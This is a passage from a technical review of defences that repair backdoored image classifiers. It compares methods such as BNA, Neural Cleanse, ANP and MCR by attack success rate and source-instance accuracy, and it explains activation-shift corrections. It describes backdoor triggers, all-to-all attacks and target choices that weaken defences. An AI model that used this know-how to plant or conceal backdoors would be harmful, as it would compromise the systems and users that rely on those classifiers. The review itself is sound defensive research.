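Xu and colleagues ran FeatureRE with class 0, airplane, as the target. Under the plus-one rule only trucks become airplanes, so even completely fixing that misclassification would have lowered ASR by only about nine points. FeatureRE did not achieve even that reduction. The single-target assumption probably explains the failures on WaNet and IAD, because FeatureRE had cut ASR on the A2O versions of these attacks to 0.03% and 0%, respectively. But it left ASR at 98.13% on the A2O version of Bpp, so its failure on the A2A version is only weak evidence that multiple targets were the problem.

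BAN's results are close to what a clean network would score. With BAN's clean accuracy of 92% to 93% and evenly spread errors, ordinary mistakes alone would produce an ASR of 0.8% to 0.9%. The results are also far below the 10% expected from a network that ignores the picture, so the repaired networks can't be ignoring triggered pictures completely. Plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 18.03% on WaNet, which is well above that 10%, so part of the backdoor still works. The two results of 3.72% could come from ordinary confusions or from an SIA between 60% and 70%. Xu and colleagues reported only ASR and clean accuracy, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

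Wang, Tian and colleagues tested six current defences on CIFAR-10 networks with a patch trigger. Against the all-to-one attack, the defences reduced ASR from 97.4% to about 12% or less. Against attacks with two or more targets, none of the six worked reliably, and ASR stayed above 70% in half of the settings.

They then made the attack stronger by choosing the targets more carefully. Their method groups similar classes and gives each group a target as different from it as possible, as measured by the network. With ten targets, every class is its own group, so only the choice of targets matters. In their example for CIFAR-10, airplanes become dogs and dogs become airplanes. Under the six defences, the method raised the ASR of ten-target attacks by 13.5 points on average compared with the plus-one rule. It should also make leftover ASR easier to interpret. A clean network will rarely mistake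 an airplane for a dog, so a residual 4% would be much harder to explain as ordinary error.

However, their claim that state-of-the-art defences fail against A2X attacks is too broad for the evidence. As they ran them, four of the six defences work on the poisoned training data, which a post-training defender doesn't have. The other two, NC and fine-pruning, repair a finished model. Fine-pruning removes neurons and then usually retrains the network a little, while NC usually made no repair because it found no target. Two other defences that repair finished models, BAN and BTI-DBF(U), kept the success rate of A2A attacks below 4%.

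The two papers used different triggers, though, which may explain much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues didn't run an A2A attack with a patch. The patch was a hard case for fine-tuning even with one target: plain fine-tuning left the A2O patch attack at 87.8% but cut A2O WaNet to 1.1%. BAN reduced the A2O patch attack to 2.0%, so it might well handle the A2A version too, but that would need testing.

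SAU doesn't need to know the target either, because the wrong label it penalises can vary between images. Wei and colleagues prove that their upper bound on backdoor risk also holds for several triggers and several targets, provided the trigger alters the image no more than the changes SAU searches through. But they define that risk as the chance that a triggered input gets the attacker's label. A network could misclassify every triggered ship and still satisfy the bound, as long as it classified none of them as "truck", so the proof doesn't guarantee anything about SIA.

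### A verdict of success without SIA

Wang, Xiang and colleagues state that one aim of mitigation is for the repaired classifier to assign a triggered input to its original source class. They tested their activation-clipping repair on ten all-to-all attacks against CIFAR-10 networks. After the repair, clean accuracy averaged 89.3% and ASR averaged 1.7%. Based on these results, they declared all the attacks "successfully mitigated", but they did not report how many triggered inputs were assigned to their source class.

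The argument about retained source information doesn't apply to these attacks, which differ from the *BadNets* kind. Wang, Xiang and colleagues paired source and target classes at random and gave each pair its own trigger. A network that detects the ship trigger can answer "truck" without recognising the ship, so the attack doesn't require it to keep any information about the source class.

The 10% floor disappears for the same reason. A repaired network could give each of the ten triggers its own fixed wrong label, regardless of the picture, and score zero on both ASR and SIA. An ASR of 1.7% in this experiment is therefore compatible with any SIA from 0% to 98.3%.

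## Why undoing the trigger's effect inside the network should restore the source label

A low attack success rate (ASR) does not guarantee correct labels, but some repairs should restore them. If a trigger changes the network's activations in a regular way, reversing that change gives the remaining layers roughly the input they would have received from the clean image. Those layers should then produce the same label as for the clean image, which is usually the source class.

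### How a trigger shifts the activations

In 2023 Li and colleagues ran the same CIFAR-10 images through a network with and without the patch trigger. They recorded how often each activation value occurred in one neuron of the penultimate layer, the last before the output. The two distributions almost coincided in a network without a backdoor but were clearly separated in a backdoored one.

They also measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Averaged over the neurons of that layer, the divergence was below 0.01 in clean networks and between 0.27 and 0.87 in backdoored ones, across six kinds of trigger.

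Li and colleagues propose that the trigger pushes the activations of different images in a similar direction. Two later papers, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), calculate this direction as the average difference between triggered and clean activations at a chosen layer.

If a network labels a ship correctly but labels the same ship with a patch as a truck, the two images must produce different activations in the penultimate layer, because the output depends only on those activations. The less obvious claim is that a simple correction, the same for every image, can undo enough of the difference to restore the correct label.

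### A theorem for two classes

Li and colleagues proved a version of this claim for a much simpler classifier. It has two equally common classes, −1 and +1, and each input x is a list of numbers. Inputs from class +1 follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ, and inputs from class −1 follow one with mean −μ, both with variance σ² in every direction. The attacker's target is +1, so the source class is −1. The trigger shifts the mean of the source-class inputs from −μ to −μ + ε and may change their variance to σ_b².

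The network has one hidden layer with batch normalisation, a common operation that subtracts a stored mean from each neuron's activation, divides by a stored standard deviation and then rescales the result. The output of neuron j is

a_j(x) = γ_j (w_j·x − m_j) ÷ √v_j + β_j

Here w_j holds the neuron's weights, m_j and v_j are the stored mean and variance, and γ_j and β_j are trained constants. The output layer computes a score for each class from these activations, and the label is the class with the higher score.

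The correction leaves all the weights alone and replaces only the stored mean and variance. Li and colleagues chose the new values so that each neuron's activation has the same mean and variance for triggered inputs as it originally had for clean source-class inputs. With r = σ_b ÷ σ, these values are:

- m*_j = r m_j + (r − 1) w_j·μ + w_j·ε
- v*_j = r² v_j

(The paper prints r instead of r² in the second formula, but its proof uses r².) If the trigger doesn't change the variance, r is 1 and the correction adds w_j·ε, the trigger's contribution to the neuron's input, to the mean that batch normalisation subtracts.

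A variable α mixes the original and corrected settings. The mean becomes α m_j + (1 − α) m*_j, and the standard deviation becomes α √v_j + (1 − α) √v*_j. At α = 1 the network is the original backdoored one, and at α = 0 it is fully corrected. According to the theorem, SIA falls steadily as α rises from 0 to 1, under three conditions:

- The classifier's error rate on clean inputs is below one half in each class.
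- The attack works on more than half of triggered inputs.
- The trigger does not increase the variance, so σ_b ≤ σ.

The proof is based on the source class's score minus the target class's score. The network labels a triggered input correctly when this difference is positive. Every step in the network is linear, so the difference also follows a Gaussian distribution, and SIA = Φ(R(α)), where R(α) is the mean of the difference divided by its standard deviation. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so SIA increases with R(α).

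R(α) is a straight line in α. At α = 0, triggered inputs produce the same distribution of activations as clean source-class inputs, which the network usually classifies correctly, so R(0) is positive. At α = 1, the attack usually succeeds, so R(1) is negative. The line therefore slopes downwards, and SIA falls as α increases. This argument proves the theorem without the third condition, which Li and colleagues used because they worked out the sign of the slope term by term.

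An invented example shows how much a partial correction achieves in this model. Suppose the network recognises 91% of clean source-class inputs but only 4% of triggered ones:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 91% | 85% | 71% | 42% | 16% | 4% |

Correcting half of the shift still leaves most triggered inputs with the wrong label, while the last tenth of the correction adds only six points.

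### Recovery among many classes

With two classes, SIA is 1 minus ASR, so the theorem proves only that ASR falls as the correction proceeds. In CIFAR-10, the network could stop labeling a ship "truck" and label it "frog" instead, and the proof does not rule this out.

Matching distributions is also a weaker requirement when there are several source classes. Suppose that after a correction, every triggered ship produces the activations of a clean frog, and every triggered frog those of a clean ship. If the defender pools ships and frogs, the clean and triggered distributions match perfectly, yet every triggered image gets the wrong label. A real correction is unlikely to fail in exactly this way, but the example shows that matching distributions does not guarantee that the correction restores the source labels.

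The result extends to any number of classes under a stronger assumption, that the trigger adds the same vector to the activations of every image. Subtracting that vector then restores each clean image's activations, and the network gives the label it would have given without the trigger. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, tested how closely real triggers fit this assumption. They added a known trigger to 100 images, averaged the resulting changes in activation, and subtracted the average from the activations of triggered images. They did this at five depths, one at a time, for seven attacks on each of three networks. Two networks classified CIFAR-10 images, and the third classified German traffic signs into 43 classes.

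At the best depth, SIA came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in ten of the 21 cases, slightly fewer than the "over half" that Ahlers and colleagues claim. The worst result was IAD on traffic signs, with an SIA of 84.1% and a clean accuracy of 97.5%. A single average shift therefore accounts for most of the wrong labels, even when there are many classes.

The depth of the correction mattered a great deal. The table gives SIA for four attacks on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, with depth 1 nearest the input:

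| Attack | No correction | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5.3% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 91.8% |
| Blended picture | 0.2% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 93.6% |
| WaNet (warping) | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% | 91.2% |
| IAD | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% | 91.3% |

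Ahlers and colleagues suggest that a correction works best at the earliest depth where the trigger causes a consistent shift. Before that point there is no common shift to subtract, and after it the network starts to discard details of the image. This fits the results for IAD, whose triggers differ from image to image, so their effects probably have little in common until late in the network.

These figures show what is possible when the defender knows the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues built a practical version that estimates the shift from incoming images flagged by a detector. After ten such images, SIA was 86.2% for the patch and 64.0% for the blended picture. Part of the drop may come from how this version chooses the depth at which to apply the correction. It works forward from the input and accepts the first correction that changes the label, whether or not the new label is right.

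Removing the trigger's direction near the output can fail. In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) used pairs of clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images to find the main direction in which the trigger shifts the penultimate layer's activations. Yu then removed each image's entire component along this direction, rather than subtracting an average. ASR fell to 13.9% for a patch, but remained at 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for a blended picture and 94.1% for a wave pattern.

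The calculation captured the trigger's direction, which for every attack was almost parallel to the output weights that produce the target class's score. But the label changes only if the fall in the target's score, plus any rise in the best other score, is larger than the target's original lead. For most images with the last three triggers, that lead was too large for the label to change.

Yu then proposed a different repair. It flags images with unusual activations and replaces those activations with one fixed vector, the average for clean images outside the target class. Average ASR dropped to 7.1%. However, all flagged images then have identical activations in the penultimate layer, so they must get the same label. With nine equally common source classes, that label is right for about one flagged image in nine. The method flagged 93% of triggered images, and the network gave nearly all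 the others the attacker's label, so overall SIA can't be much above 10%. Yu reported ASR, clean accuracy and accuracy on the target class, but not SIA.

### How BNA makes the correction

The repair that Li and colleagues built on their theorem, batch normalization alteration (BNA), tries to restore the clean activations instead of replacing them. It doesn't assume that the defender knows the trigger. The defender proceeds as follows:

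1. For every ordered pair of classes, find the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images of the first class to the second. Pairs that need an unusually small pattern are suspicious. If there are none, leave the network alone.
2. For each suspected target class, estimate one trigger that works on all its suspected source classes, and add it to clean images from those classes.
3. Run the images through the network with and without this trigger, and make a histogram of each neuron's activations for both sets.
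4. Adjust the activations of the triggered images until their histograms match the clean ones as closely as possible. Keep the result as a second, corrected network for that target.

Searching over pairs lets the method handle all-to-all attacks. CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs, and such an attack uses only ten, so the other 80 provide a normal range for comparison.

The search can still produce false alarms. In an all-to-all patch attack, it correctly flagged the airplane-to-automobile pair, with an estimated patch of about 3 pixels, but it also flagged the ship-to-automobile pair, with a patch of about 8 pixels. Li and colleagues then looked for one patch that worked on both airplanes and ships. It needed about 27 pixels, so the two pairs evidently didn't share a trigger, and Li and colleagues discarded the ship-to-automobile pair.

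In step 4, BNA transforms each activation z into

h(z) = max{min{(z − μ) ÷ σ, ω}, υ}

In this formula, μ and σ are adjustable numbers for each neuron, not the input mean and spread used in the theorem. Changing μ moves the histogram, and changing σ stretches or narrows it. The limits ω and υ cut off values that are too high or too low. Real activations are often not Gaussian, so matching only their means and variances, as the theorem does, may not be enough. The defender chooses the four numbers by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the difference between the histograms.

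The networks in the experiments already had batch normalisation, so Li and colleagues adjusted its stored means and standard deviations instead of adding a new transformation. This changed fewer than 10,000 numbers in a network with about 11 million trainable parameters. The journal version of the paper, *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the procedure took less than 165 seconds on one graphics card, while training the network took about 20 minutes.

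BNA uses both the original network and the corrected one. The original network classifies every image first, and BNA keeps its label unless that label is a suspected target. If it is a suspected target, such as "truck", the corrected network classifies the image again. If both networks output "truck", the image is probably a real truck. If the corrected network outputs a different label, BNA treats the image as triggered and uses the new label.

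This rule protects most clean images from mistakes in the correction. Against the all-to-one patch attack, BNA flagged 98.7% of triggered images, but also 13.9% of clean trucks. Since trucks make up a tenth of the test images, these false alarms lowered clean accuracy by about 1.4 points. The overall drop was only 0.9 points, presumably because the second network also corrected some images that the first had mistaken for trucks. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a suspected target, so every image goes through a corrected network and this protection is weaker.

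### Why clean accuracy limits recovery

Suppose a correction is perfect, so that every triggered image produces exactly the same activations as its clean version. The network then repeats the mistakes it makes on clean images. If it classifies a clean image of a ship as an airplane, it will classify the triggered version as an airplane too. SIA therefore equals clean accuracy on the same images.

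In practice, clean accuracy is only an approximate limit on SIA. For the patch attack on traffic signs, Ahlers and colleagues measured an SIA of 96.5% and a clean accuracy of 96.1%. An imperfect correction can turn a few ordinary errors into correct labels by chance. Clean accuracy also usually includes images of the target class, while SIA usually leaves them out.

The limit on source-instance accuracy (SIA) depends on how accurate the network is after the repair. BNA does not change the trained weights, but Neural Cleanse (NC) retrains all of them, here on 1,000 images. Against the patch attack, this retraining lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 88.0%. Even if NC had removed the trigger's effect completely, SIA would have reached only about 88%. The measured SIA was 85.3%.

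With ten clean images per class instead of 100, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) lowered the same attack's ASR to 1.2%. SIA was only 63.2%, but clean accuracy was almost as low, at 64.6%. The trigger now made little difference because the network had become bad at recognising images with or without it.

Retraining on little data can also reduce clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) used NC with 500 clean images to repair networks with a WaNet backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.3%, but the attack success rate was 99.6% and source-instance accuracy was 0.3%.

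One of their results seems to break the limit. After NC repaired networks backdoored by a label-consistent attack, they recognised 83.9% of triggered images but only 68.4% of clean ones. However, the 83.9% and the ASR reported for the same test, 20.7%, add up to more than 100%, so either one of these two figures is wrong or they cover different images.

The limit helps explain why BNA had a higher SIA than NC against the patch attack, even though NC brought the clean and triggered distributions closer together (an average KL divergence of 0.005, against 0.029 for BNA). Li and colleagues point out that NC matches triggered images to the clean behaviour of a retrained network, which has become less accurate. The theorem doesn't cover this comparison, because it varies the correction while keeping the weights fixed.

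Lower clean accuracy is probably not the whole explanation. NC left the smaller divergence in four of the six all-to-one attacks that Li and colleagues compared. In all four, SIA fell further below clean accuracy with NC than with BNA. For a faint chessboard trigger, the shortfall was 4.2 points with NC and 2.9 with BNA. The comparison is rough, because BNA's clean accuracy comes mostly from the original network, but it suggests that the distributions of single neurons in one layer do not fully predict whether the correct label will return.

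Retraining is also sensitive to the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. The NC paper doesn't give the rate it used, so in 2021 Li and colleagues tried six on a network with a white patch as its trigger:

| Learning rate | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 11.1% | 42.9% | 60.3% | 80.9% | 71.0% | 63.5% |

A very high rate probably damages the classifier, while a very low one probably leaves part of the backdoor in place. Li and colleagues did not report ASR or clean accuracy for these runs, and those measurements would help test this explanation. They used NC's best SIA when comparing it with other methods, but a real defender can't measure SIA, so they can't choose the rate this way.

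### Inferring the source class without removing the shift

The two-step method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2021 leaves the shifted activations unchanged. It infers the source class from density models, which give the probability of different combinations of activations for triggered images of each class. The defender builds these models with an estimated trigger. This trigger may look quite different from the real one, but Li and colleagues expected both to activate the same neurons in the deeper layers. Another density model describes clean images of the target class.

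When the network labels a new image "truck", the defender keeps that label if the model for clean trucks fits best. Otherwise, the defender treats the image as triggered and assigns it the class of the best-fitting model.

For backdoors trained on all nine non-target classes of CIFAR-10, the method was much better at detecting triggered images than at identifying their source classes:

| Trigger | Triggered images detected | SIA |
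|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.97% | 69.5% |
| Single pixel | 94.5% | 63.2% |
| White patch | 99.9% | 89.5% |

The method only has to distinguish triggered images from clean trucks to detect a trigger, and it did so without flagging any clean trucks. Finding the source class is harder because the method has to distinguish nine groups of images that the network has learned to label the same way. In a test with photographs of 20 public figures and a watermark as the trigger, it detected every triggered image but inferred the right person for only 55.1% of them.

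These results also show that an all-to-one network can retain information about the source class, even though such a backdoor doesn't need it. The network labelled nearly all the triggered images "truck", but its penultimate layer could be used to identify the source class of 63% to 89% of them. The network may retain more information than the density models can use. With a larger clean set and the best learning rate, NC restored the correct label for 87.7% of the chessboard images, although its retraining may have used information from earlier layers.

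Using activations from earlier layers hardly affected detection, but it made the inferred classes less accurate. For the chessboard trigger, SIA fell from 69.5% in the penultimate layer to 49.3% at the fourth convolutional layer from the end, while detection stayed at 99.97%. Ahlers and colleagues, by contrast, often got better results from correcting activations in earlier layers. This is probably because their corrected activations still pass through the rest of the network, which classifies them. The density models must separate the classes using one layer's activations, and a network usually separates its classes most clearly near the output.

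## What low and high values reveal about a defence

If a repair undoes the trigger's effect, the network should classify triggered images almost as well as clean ones. In 2023 Li and colleagues tested this for seven repairs, reporting clean accuracy (ACC), attack success rate (ASR) and source inference accuracy (SIA) for each. Most of the repairs that lowered ASR also restored most of the correct labels. The exceptions are more informative, because several of them look successful when judged only by ACC and ASR.

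### Seven repairs and twelve kinds of attack

The networks were all ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. There were six triggers:

- Patch: a random block of 3 by 3 pixels.
- Chessboard: a faint pattern over the whole image, which changes pixels by 2 brightness levels out of 255.
- L0: an invisible trigger that changes only six pixels.
- L2: an invisible trigger with a limit on its overall strength.
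- Single pixel: one pixel changed by 75 levels.
- WaNet: a slight warping of the image.

Li and colleagues used each trigger in an all-to-one attack (A2O), with truck as the target, and in an all-to-all attack (A2A). They made five networks per trigger for each kind of attack, 60 in total. They poisoned 100 images from each source class for most A2O attacks and 300 for most A2A attacks, but used 900 and 1,500 for WaNet. They gave the defender 1,000 clean images from the test set and used the other 9,000 for measurement.

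Of the seven repairs, NC and I-BAU unlearn an estimated trigger or alteration, ANP prunes neurons, and NAD and ARGD use distillation. MCR picks a model from a path between two others, and BNA corrects activations. Each cell below gives ACC / ASR / SIA in per cent, averaged over five attacks.

All-to-one attacks:

| Repair | Patch | Chessboard | L0 | L2 | Single pixel | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
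| None | 91.2 / 95.7 / 4.0 | 91.4 / 96.9 / 2.9 | 91.4 / 99.9 / 0.1 | 91.3 / 98.9 / 1.1 | 91.4 / 89.1 / 10.2 | 90.3 / 91.5 / 7.7 |
| NC | 88.0 / 1.3 / 85.3 | 87.4 / 0.6 / 83.1 | 88.4 / 1.2 / 86.5 | 87.5 / 0.8 / 79.3 | 88.5 / 3.4 / 83.6 | 87.5 / 1.4 / 82.3 |
| I-BAU | 85.0 / 0.9 / 83.0 | 88.1 / 19.7 / 64.0 | 84.5 / 0.9 / 82.8 | 88.3 / 26.0 / 55.5 | 86.7 / 1.7 / 84.8 | 87.8 / 13.4 / 70.6 |
| ANP | 86.4 / 4.7 / 81.8 | 82.4 / 33.5 / 45.9 | 84.6 / 8.4 / 77.0 | 83.5 / 47.0 / 33.5 | 82.0 / 12.3 / 70.6 | 83.0 / 2.6 / 73.7 |
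| NAD | 88.1 / 1.9 / 85.0 | 88.0 / 8.7 / 77.1 | 89.6 / 3.6 / 85.0 | 89.9 / 2.5 / 82.2 | 88.1 / 6.7 / 81.2 | 85.9 / 5.7 / 77.1 |
| ARGD | 86.9 / 3.7 / 82.2 | 88.0 / 1.0 / 86.6 | 88.8 / 0.8 / 87.3 | 86.7 / 1.3 / 81.7 | 89.0 / 9.6 / 79.3 | 87.4 / 1.1 / 82.8 |
| MCR | 87.5 / 14.5 / 75.7 | 81.3 / 60.2 / 31.5 | 85.3 / 29.0 / 9.3 | 86.9 / 97.7 / 2.1 | 88.9 / 1.4 / 85.7 | 88.1 / 2.7 / 80.0 |
| BNA | 90.3 / 1.4 / 88.4 | 90.7 / 1.3 / 87.9 | 90.7 / 0.3 / 89.2 | 90.1 / 0.4 / 83.8 | 90.6 / 1.0 / 88.6 | 89.5 / 0.4 / 85.3 |

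All-to-all attacks:

| Repair | Patch | Chessboard | L0 | L2 | Single pixel | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 / 86.6 / 4.3 | 91.0 / 86.9 / 2.6 | 91.3 / 89.7 / 1.5 | 91.3 / 86.2 / 1.9 | 90.6 / 85.5 / 5.9 | 89.9 / 82.2 / 7.1 |
| NC | 87.6 / 1.5 / 86.1 | 87.8 / 1.6 / 86.0 | 87.7 / 1.5 / 86.5 | 86.9 / 1.8 / 82.5 | 86.1 / 1.9 / 84.8 | 87.6 / 13.8 / 71.8 |
| I-BAU | 87.6 / 1.6 / 85.8 | 87.2 / 8.1 / 77.6 | 88.0 / 1.3 / 86.7 | 87.3 / 33.5 / 49.3 | 87.5 / 1.5 / 86.1 | 87.0 / 12.5 / 72.7 |
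| ANP | 84.9 / 12.0 / 72.1 | 85.8 / 9.3 / 71.7 | 86.5 / 13.3 / 73.2 | 84.2 / 26.5 / 49.8 | 84.1 / 5.0 / 79.4 | 86.1 / 8.4 / 74.5 |
| NAD | 88.2 / 71.3 / 15.2 | 89.1 / 6.8 / 80.8 | 90.5 / 4.6 / 85.3 | 87.8 / 1.9 / 83.4 | 87.6 / 6.5 / 80.8 | 89.6 / 10.6 / 77.7 |
| ARGD | 84.8 / 8.4 / 75.4 | 87.7 / 1.2 / 86.9 | 88.9 / 1.2 / 87.9 | 85.8 / 1.8 / 83.0 | 87.3 / 4.5 / 83.0 | 87.6 / 3.6 / 82.4 |
| MCR | 88.4 / 10.0 / 8.1 | 86.2 / 10.0 / 11.6 | 88.3 / 0.0 / 10.0 | 84.8 / 9.7 / 35.2 | 86.1 / 11.7 / 22.4 | 86.6 / 9.7 / 77.9 |
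| BNA | 89.5 / 1.9 / 88.4 | 86.2 / 2.0 / 88.2 | 89.4 / 1.1 / 89.4 | 86.4 / 1.7 / 85.2 | 89.2 / 2.3 / 88.1 | 87.9 / 1.9 / 86.1 |

BNA has the highest SIA in all twelve columns, but it is the method that Li and colleagues were proposing. They tuned the other methods' settings for the best results, which a real defender couldn't do without the real trigger, but they also gave those methods less clean data than the original papers used. NC originally used 10% of the training set and NAD 5%, compared with 2% here. BNA also benefited from knowledge that a defender would lack. Li and colleagues used one procedure to estimate patches and another for fainter triggers, and for WaNet they lowered the threshold for calling a pair of classes suspicious from 7 to 3.

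Two further figures make the tables easier to read: the other-class rate and the gap, which is ACC minus SIA. The gap is roughly how many points of accuracy the repaired network loses when someone adds the trigger. (It is only rough for A2O attacks, because ACC includes pictures of trucks and SIA doesn't.) Averaged over the six triggers, the results are:

| Repair | A2O: ASR | SIA | Gap | Other-class | A2A: ASR | SIA | Gap | Other-class |
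|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 4.3 | 86.8 | 0.3 | 86.2 | 3.9 | 87.0 | 9.9 |
| NC | 1.5 | 83.4 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 | 83.0 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| I-BAU | 10.4 | 73.4 | 13.3 | 16.1 | 9.8 | 76.4 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| ANP | 18.1 | 63.7 | 19.9 | 18.2 | 12.4 | 70.1 | 15.2 | 17.5 |
| NAD | 4.9 | 81.3 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 16.9 | 70.6 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| ARGD | 2.9 | 83.3 | 4.5 | 13.8 | 3.5 | 83.1 | 3.9 | 13.5 |
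| MCR | 34.2 | 47.4 | 38.9 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 27.5 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| BNA | 0.8 | 87.2 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 87.6 | 0.5 | 10.6 |

Against the A2A attacks, MCR ranks fourth of seven by average ASR, ahead of I-BAU, ANP and NAD. It ranks last by SIA, more than 40 points behind the next-worst defence.

### The trigger still disrupts the network

MCR's result on the A2A patch attack illustrates that difference. Its ASR fell from 86.6% to 10.0%, and clean accuracy fell by less than three points, to 88.4%. But SIA was only 8.1%, so adding the nine-pixel patch still lowered the repaired network's accuracy by 80 points. The other 81.9% of triggered images got wrong labels other than the attacker's targets. ASR and clean accuracy alone could therefore make the repair look like a partial success.

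The patch can't be hiding the objects, because networks defended with NC and BNA correctly classified 86.1% and 88.4% of triggered images in the same kind of attack. The trigger no longer sends images to the attacker's chosen classes, but it still prevents the network from recognising the objects.

The ASR and SIA are both close to the 10% that a network would score if it ignored the image. The SIA is slightly too low to be chance over so many test images, so the labels probably still depend a little on the image. These figures don't show which wrong labels the network gives. It might label every triggered image a frog, or scatter the images across all ten classes.

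A confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class receives each label, would distinguish constant output from scattered labels. Constant output would put every image in one column, while scatter would spread the images over all ten. If the patch always produces "frog", the network has a working all-to-one backdoor with a new target, which an attacker could discover by trying the patch on a few images. If the labels are scattered, the attacker can cause errors but can't choose which label the network gives.

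On the A2A version of WaNet, MCR left an ASR of 9.7%, within half a point of the earlier result, but SIA was 77.9%. The repaired network classified most triggered images correctly, compared with very few in the earlier case.

MCR's result for the L0 trigger is harder to explain. Li and colleagues report an ASR of exactly 0.0% and an SIA of exactly 10.0%. If the network gave every image the same label, SIA would be 10%, but ASR should then be 10% too. The network may have behaved unusually in all five attacks, but a counting error seems at least as likely.

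All-to-one attacks can produce an even more misleading ASR. In a separate test, Li and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images in the A2O chessboard attack. With 250 from each source class, the results for ANP and NC were:

| Repair | ACC | ASR | SIA | Gap | Other-class rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 76.1% | 0.4% | 37.0% | 39.1 | 62.6% |
| NC | 88.0% | 0.6% | 85.3% | 2.7 | 14.0% |

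ANP scores slightly better on ASR, even though it left most triggered images with the wrong label. Lower clean accuracy explains only some of these errors, because the pruned network still recognised 76% of clean images. ANP's results were also erratic. With 100 poisoned images per class instead of 250, ASR after ANP was 85.4%, while the average for that setting over five attacks was 33.5%. The averages in the main tables can therefore hide very different outcomes for individual networks.

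### The repair has damaged the whole network

A low SIA doesn't always mean that the trigger is still doing something. When Li and colleagues gave the defender only ten clean images per class, the results for the A2O patch attack were:

| Repair | ACC | ASR | SIA | Gap | Other-class rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 88.5% | 25.3% | 68.4% | 20.1 | 6.3% |
| I-BAU | 85.4% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 33.9 | 6.8% |
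| ANP | 64.6% | 1.2% | 63.2% | 1.4 | 35.6% |
| NAD | 87.3% | 88.8% | 10.1% | 77.2 | 1.1% |
| ARGD | 49.5% | 2.3% | 47.3% | 2.2 | 50.4% |
| MCR | 86.5% | 80.8% | 16.8% | 69.7 | 2.4% |
| BNA | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2.2 | 10.1% |

ANP's SIA was low because the network had become bad at classifying any input, with or without the patch. ARGD did even more damage. Both defences largely removed the backdoor, but they also made the classifier much less useful.

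ANP also has the lowest ASR and the smallest gap in this table. Ranking the repairs by either figure would put it ahead of BNA, even though BNA's accuracy on triggered images is 25 percentage points higher. The gap helps explain a low SIA but can't replace it, because the gap is also small when a network classifies images very poorly without the trigger.

Some of the damage occurs even when there is no backdoor to remove. When Li and colleagues applied the repairs to an unattacked network, ANP cut its clean accuracy by 18.8 points, I-BAU by 6.8 and ARGD by 3.4. NC and BNA detected no backdoor and left the network unchanged.

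The damage can be much worse on harder tasks. Abad and colleagues tested defences on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. All but one either left ASR high or reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing. Reporting ASR without clean accuracy would make the second kind of result look like a success. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 65% of those from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences had a reported ASR, but only about 48% and 39% had a reported clean accuracy.

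Repair can also damage particular classes without lowering overall clean accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) compared each class's accuracy before and after repair. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a repair called D3 reduced ASR to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

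If one of C equally common classes loses δ points of accuracy and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only δ/C. A loss of 25 points in one of 100 classes lowers the average by a quarter of a point, and a small gain elsewhere can cancel it. Song and colleagues studied clean images, but SIA is also an average over classes, so it can hide failures in the same way. Suppose a repair restores 91% of triggered images from eight of CIFAR-10's nine source classes and none from the ninth. SIA would still be 80.9%, close to many of the results in the main tables. Reporting SIA for each source class would show such a failure.

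### The trigger may be hiding the object

Li and colleagues also tested two triggers that alter the whole picture more strongly. One blends in a Hello Kitty image at 15% strength. The other, called SIG, adds a sinusoidal wave pattern of light and dark stripes. They tested these triggers only in all-to-one attacks, and without MCR. The cells again give ACC / ASR / SIA in per cent:

| Repair | Hello Kitty blend | SIG |
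|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 / 97.3 / 2.5 | 92.7 / 99.9 / 0.1 |
| NC | 81.3 / 4.9 / 55.9 | 82.3 / 14.1 / 29.8 |
| I-BAU | 79.3 / 74.2 / 14.3 | 57.0 / 25.9 / 13.2 |
| ANP | 86.7 / 51.2 / 33.7 | 82.5 / 94.5 / 3.8 |
| NAD | 82.2 / 5.2 / 60.0 | 77.9 / 32.2 / 25.0 |
| ARGD | 48.6 / 7.8 / 41.8 | 42.3 / 9.9 / 32.7 |
| BNA | 89.4 / 12.8 / 62.5 | 87.2 / 1.6 / 33.6 |

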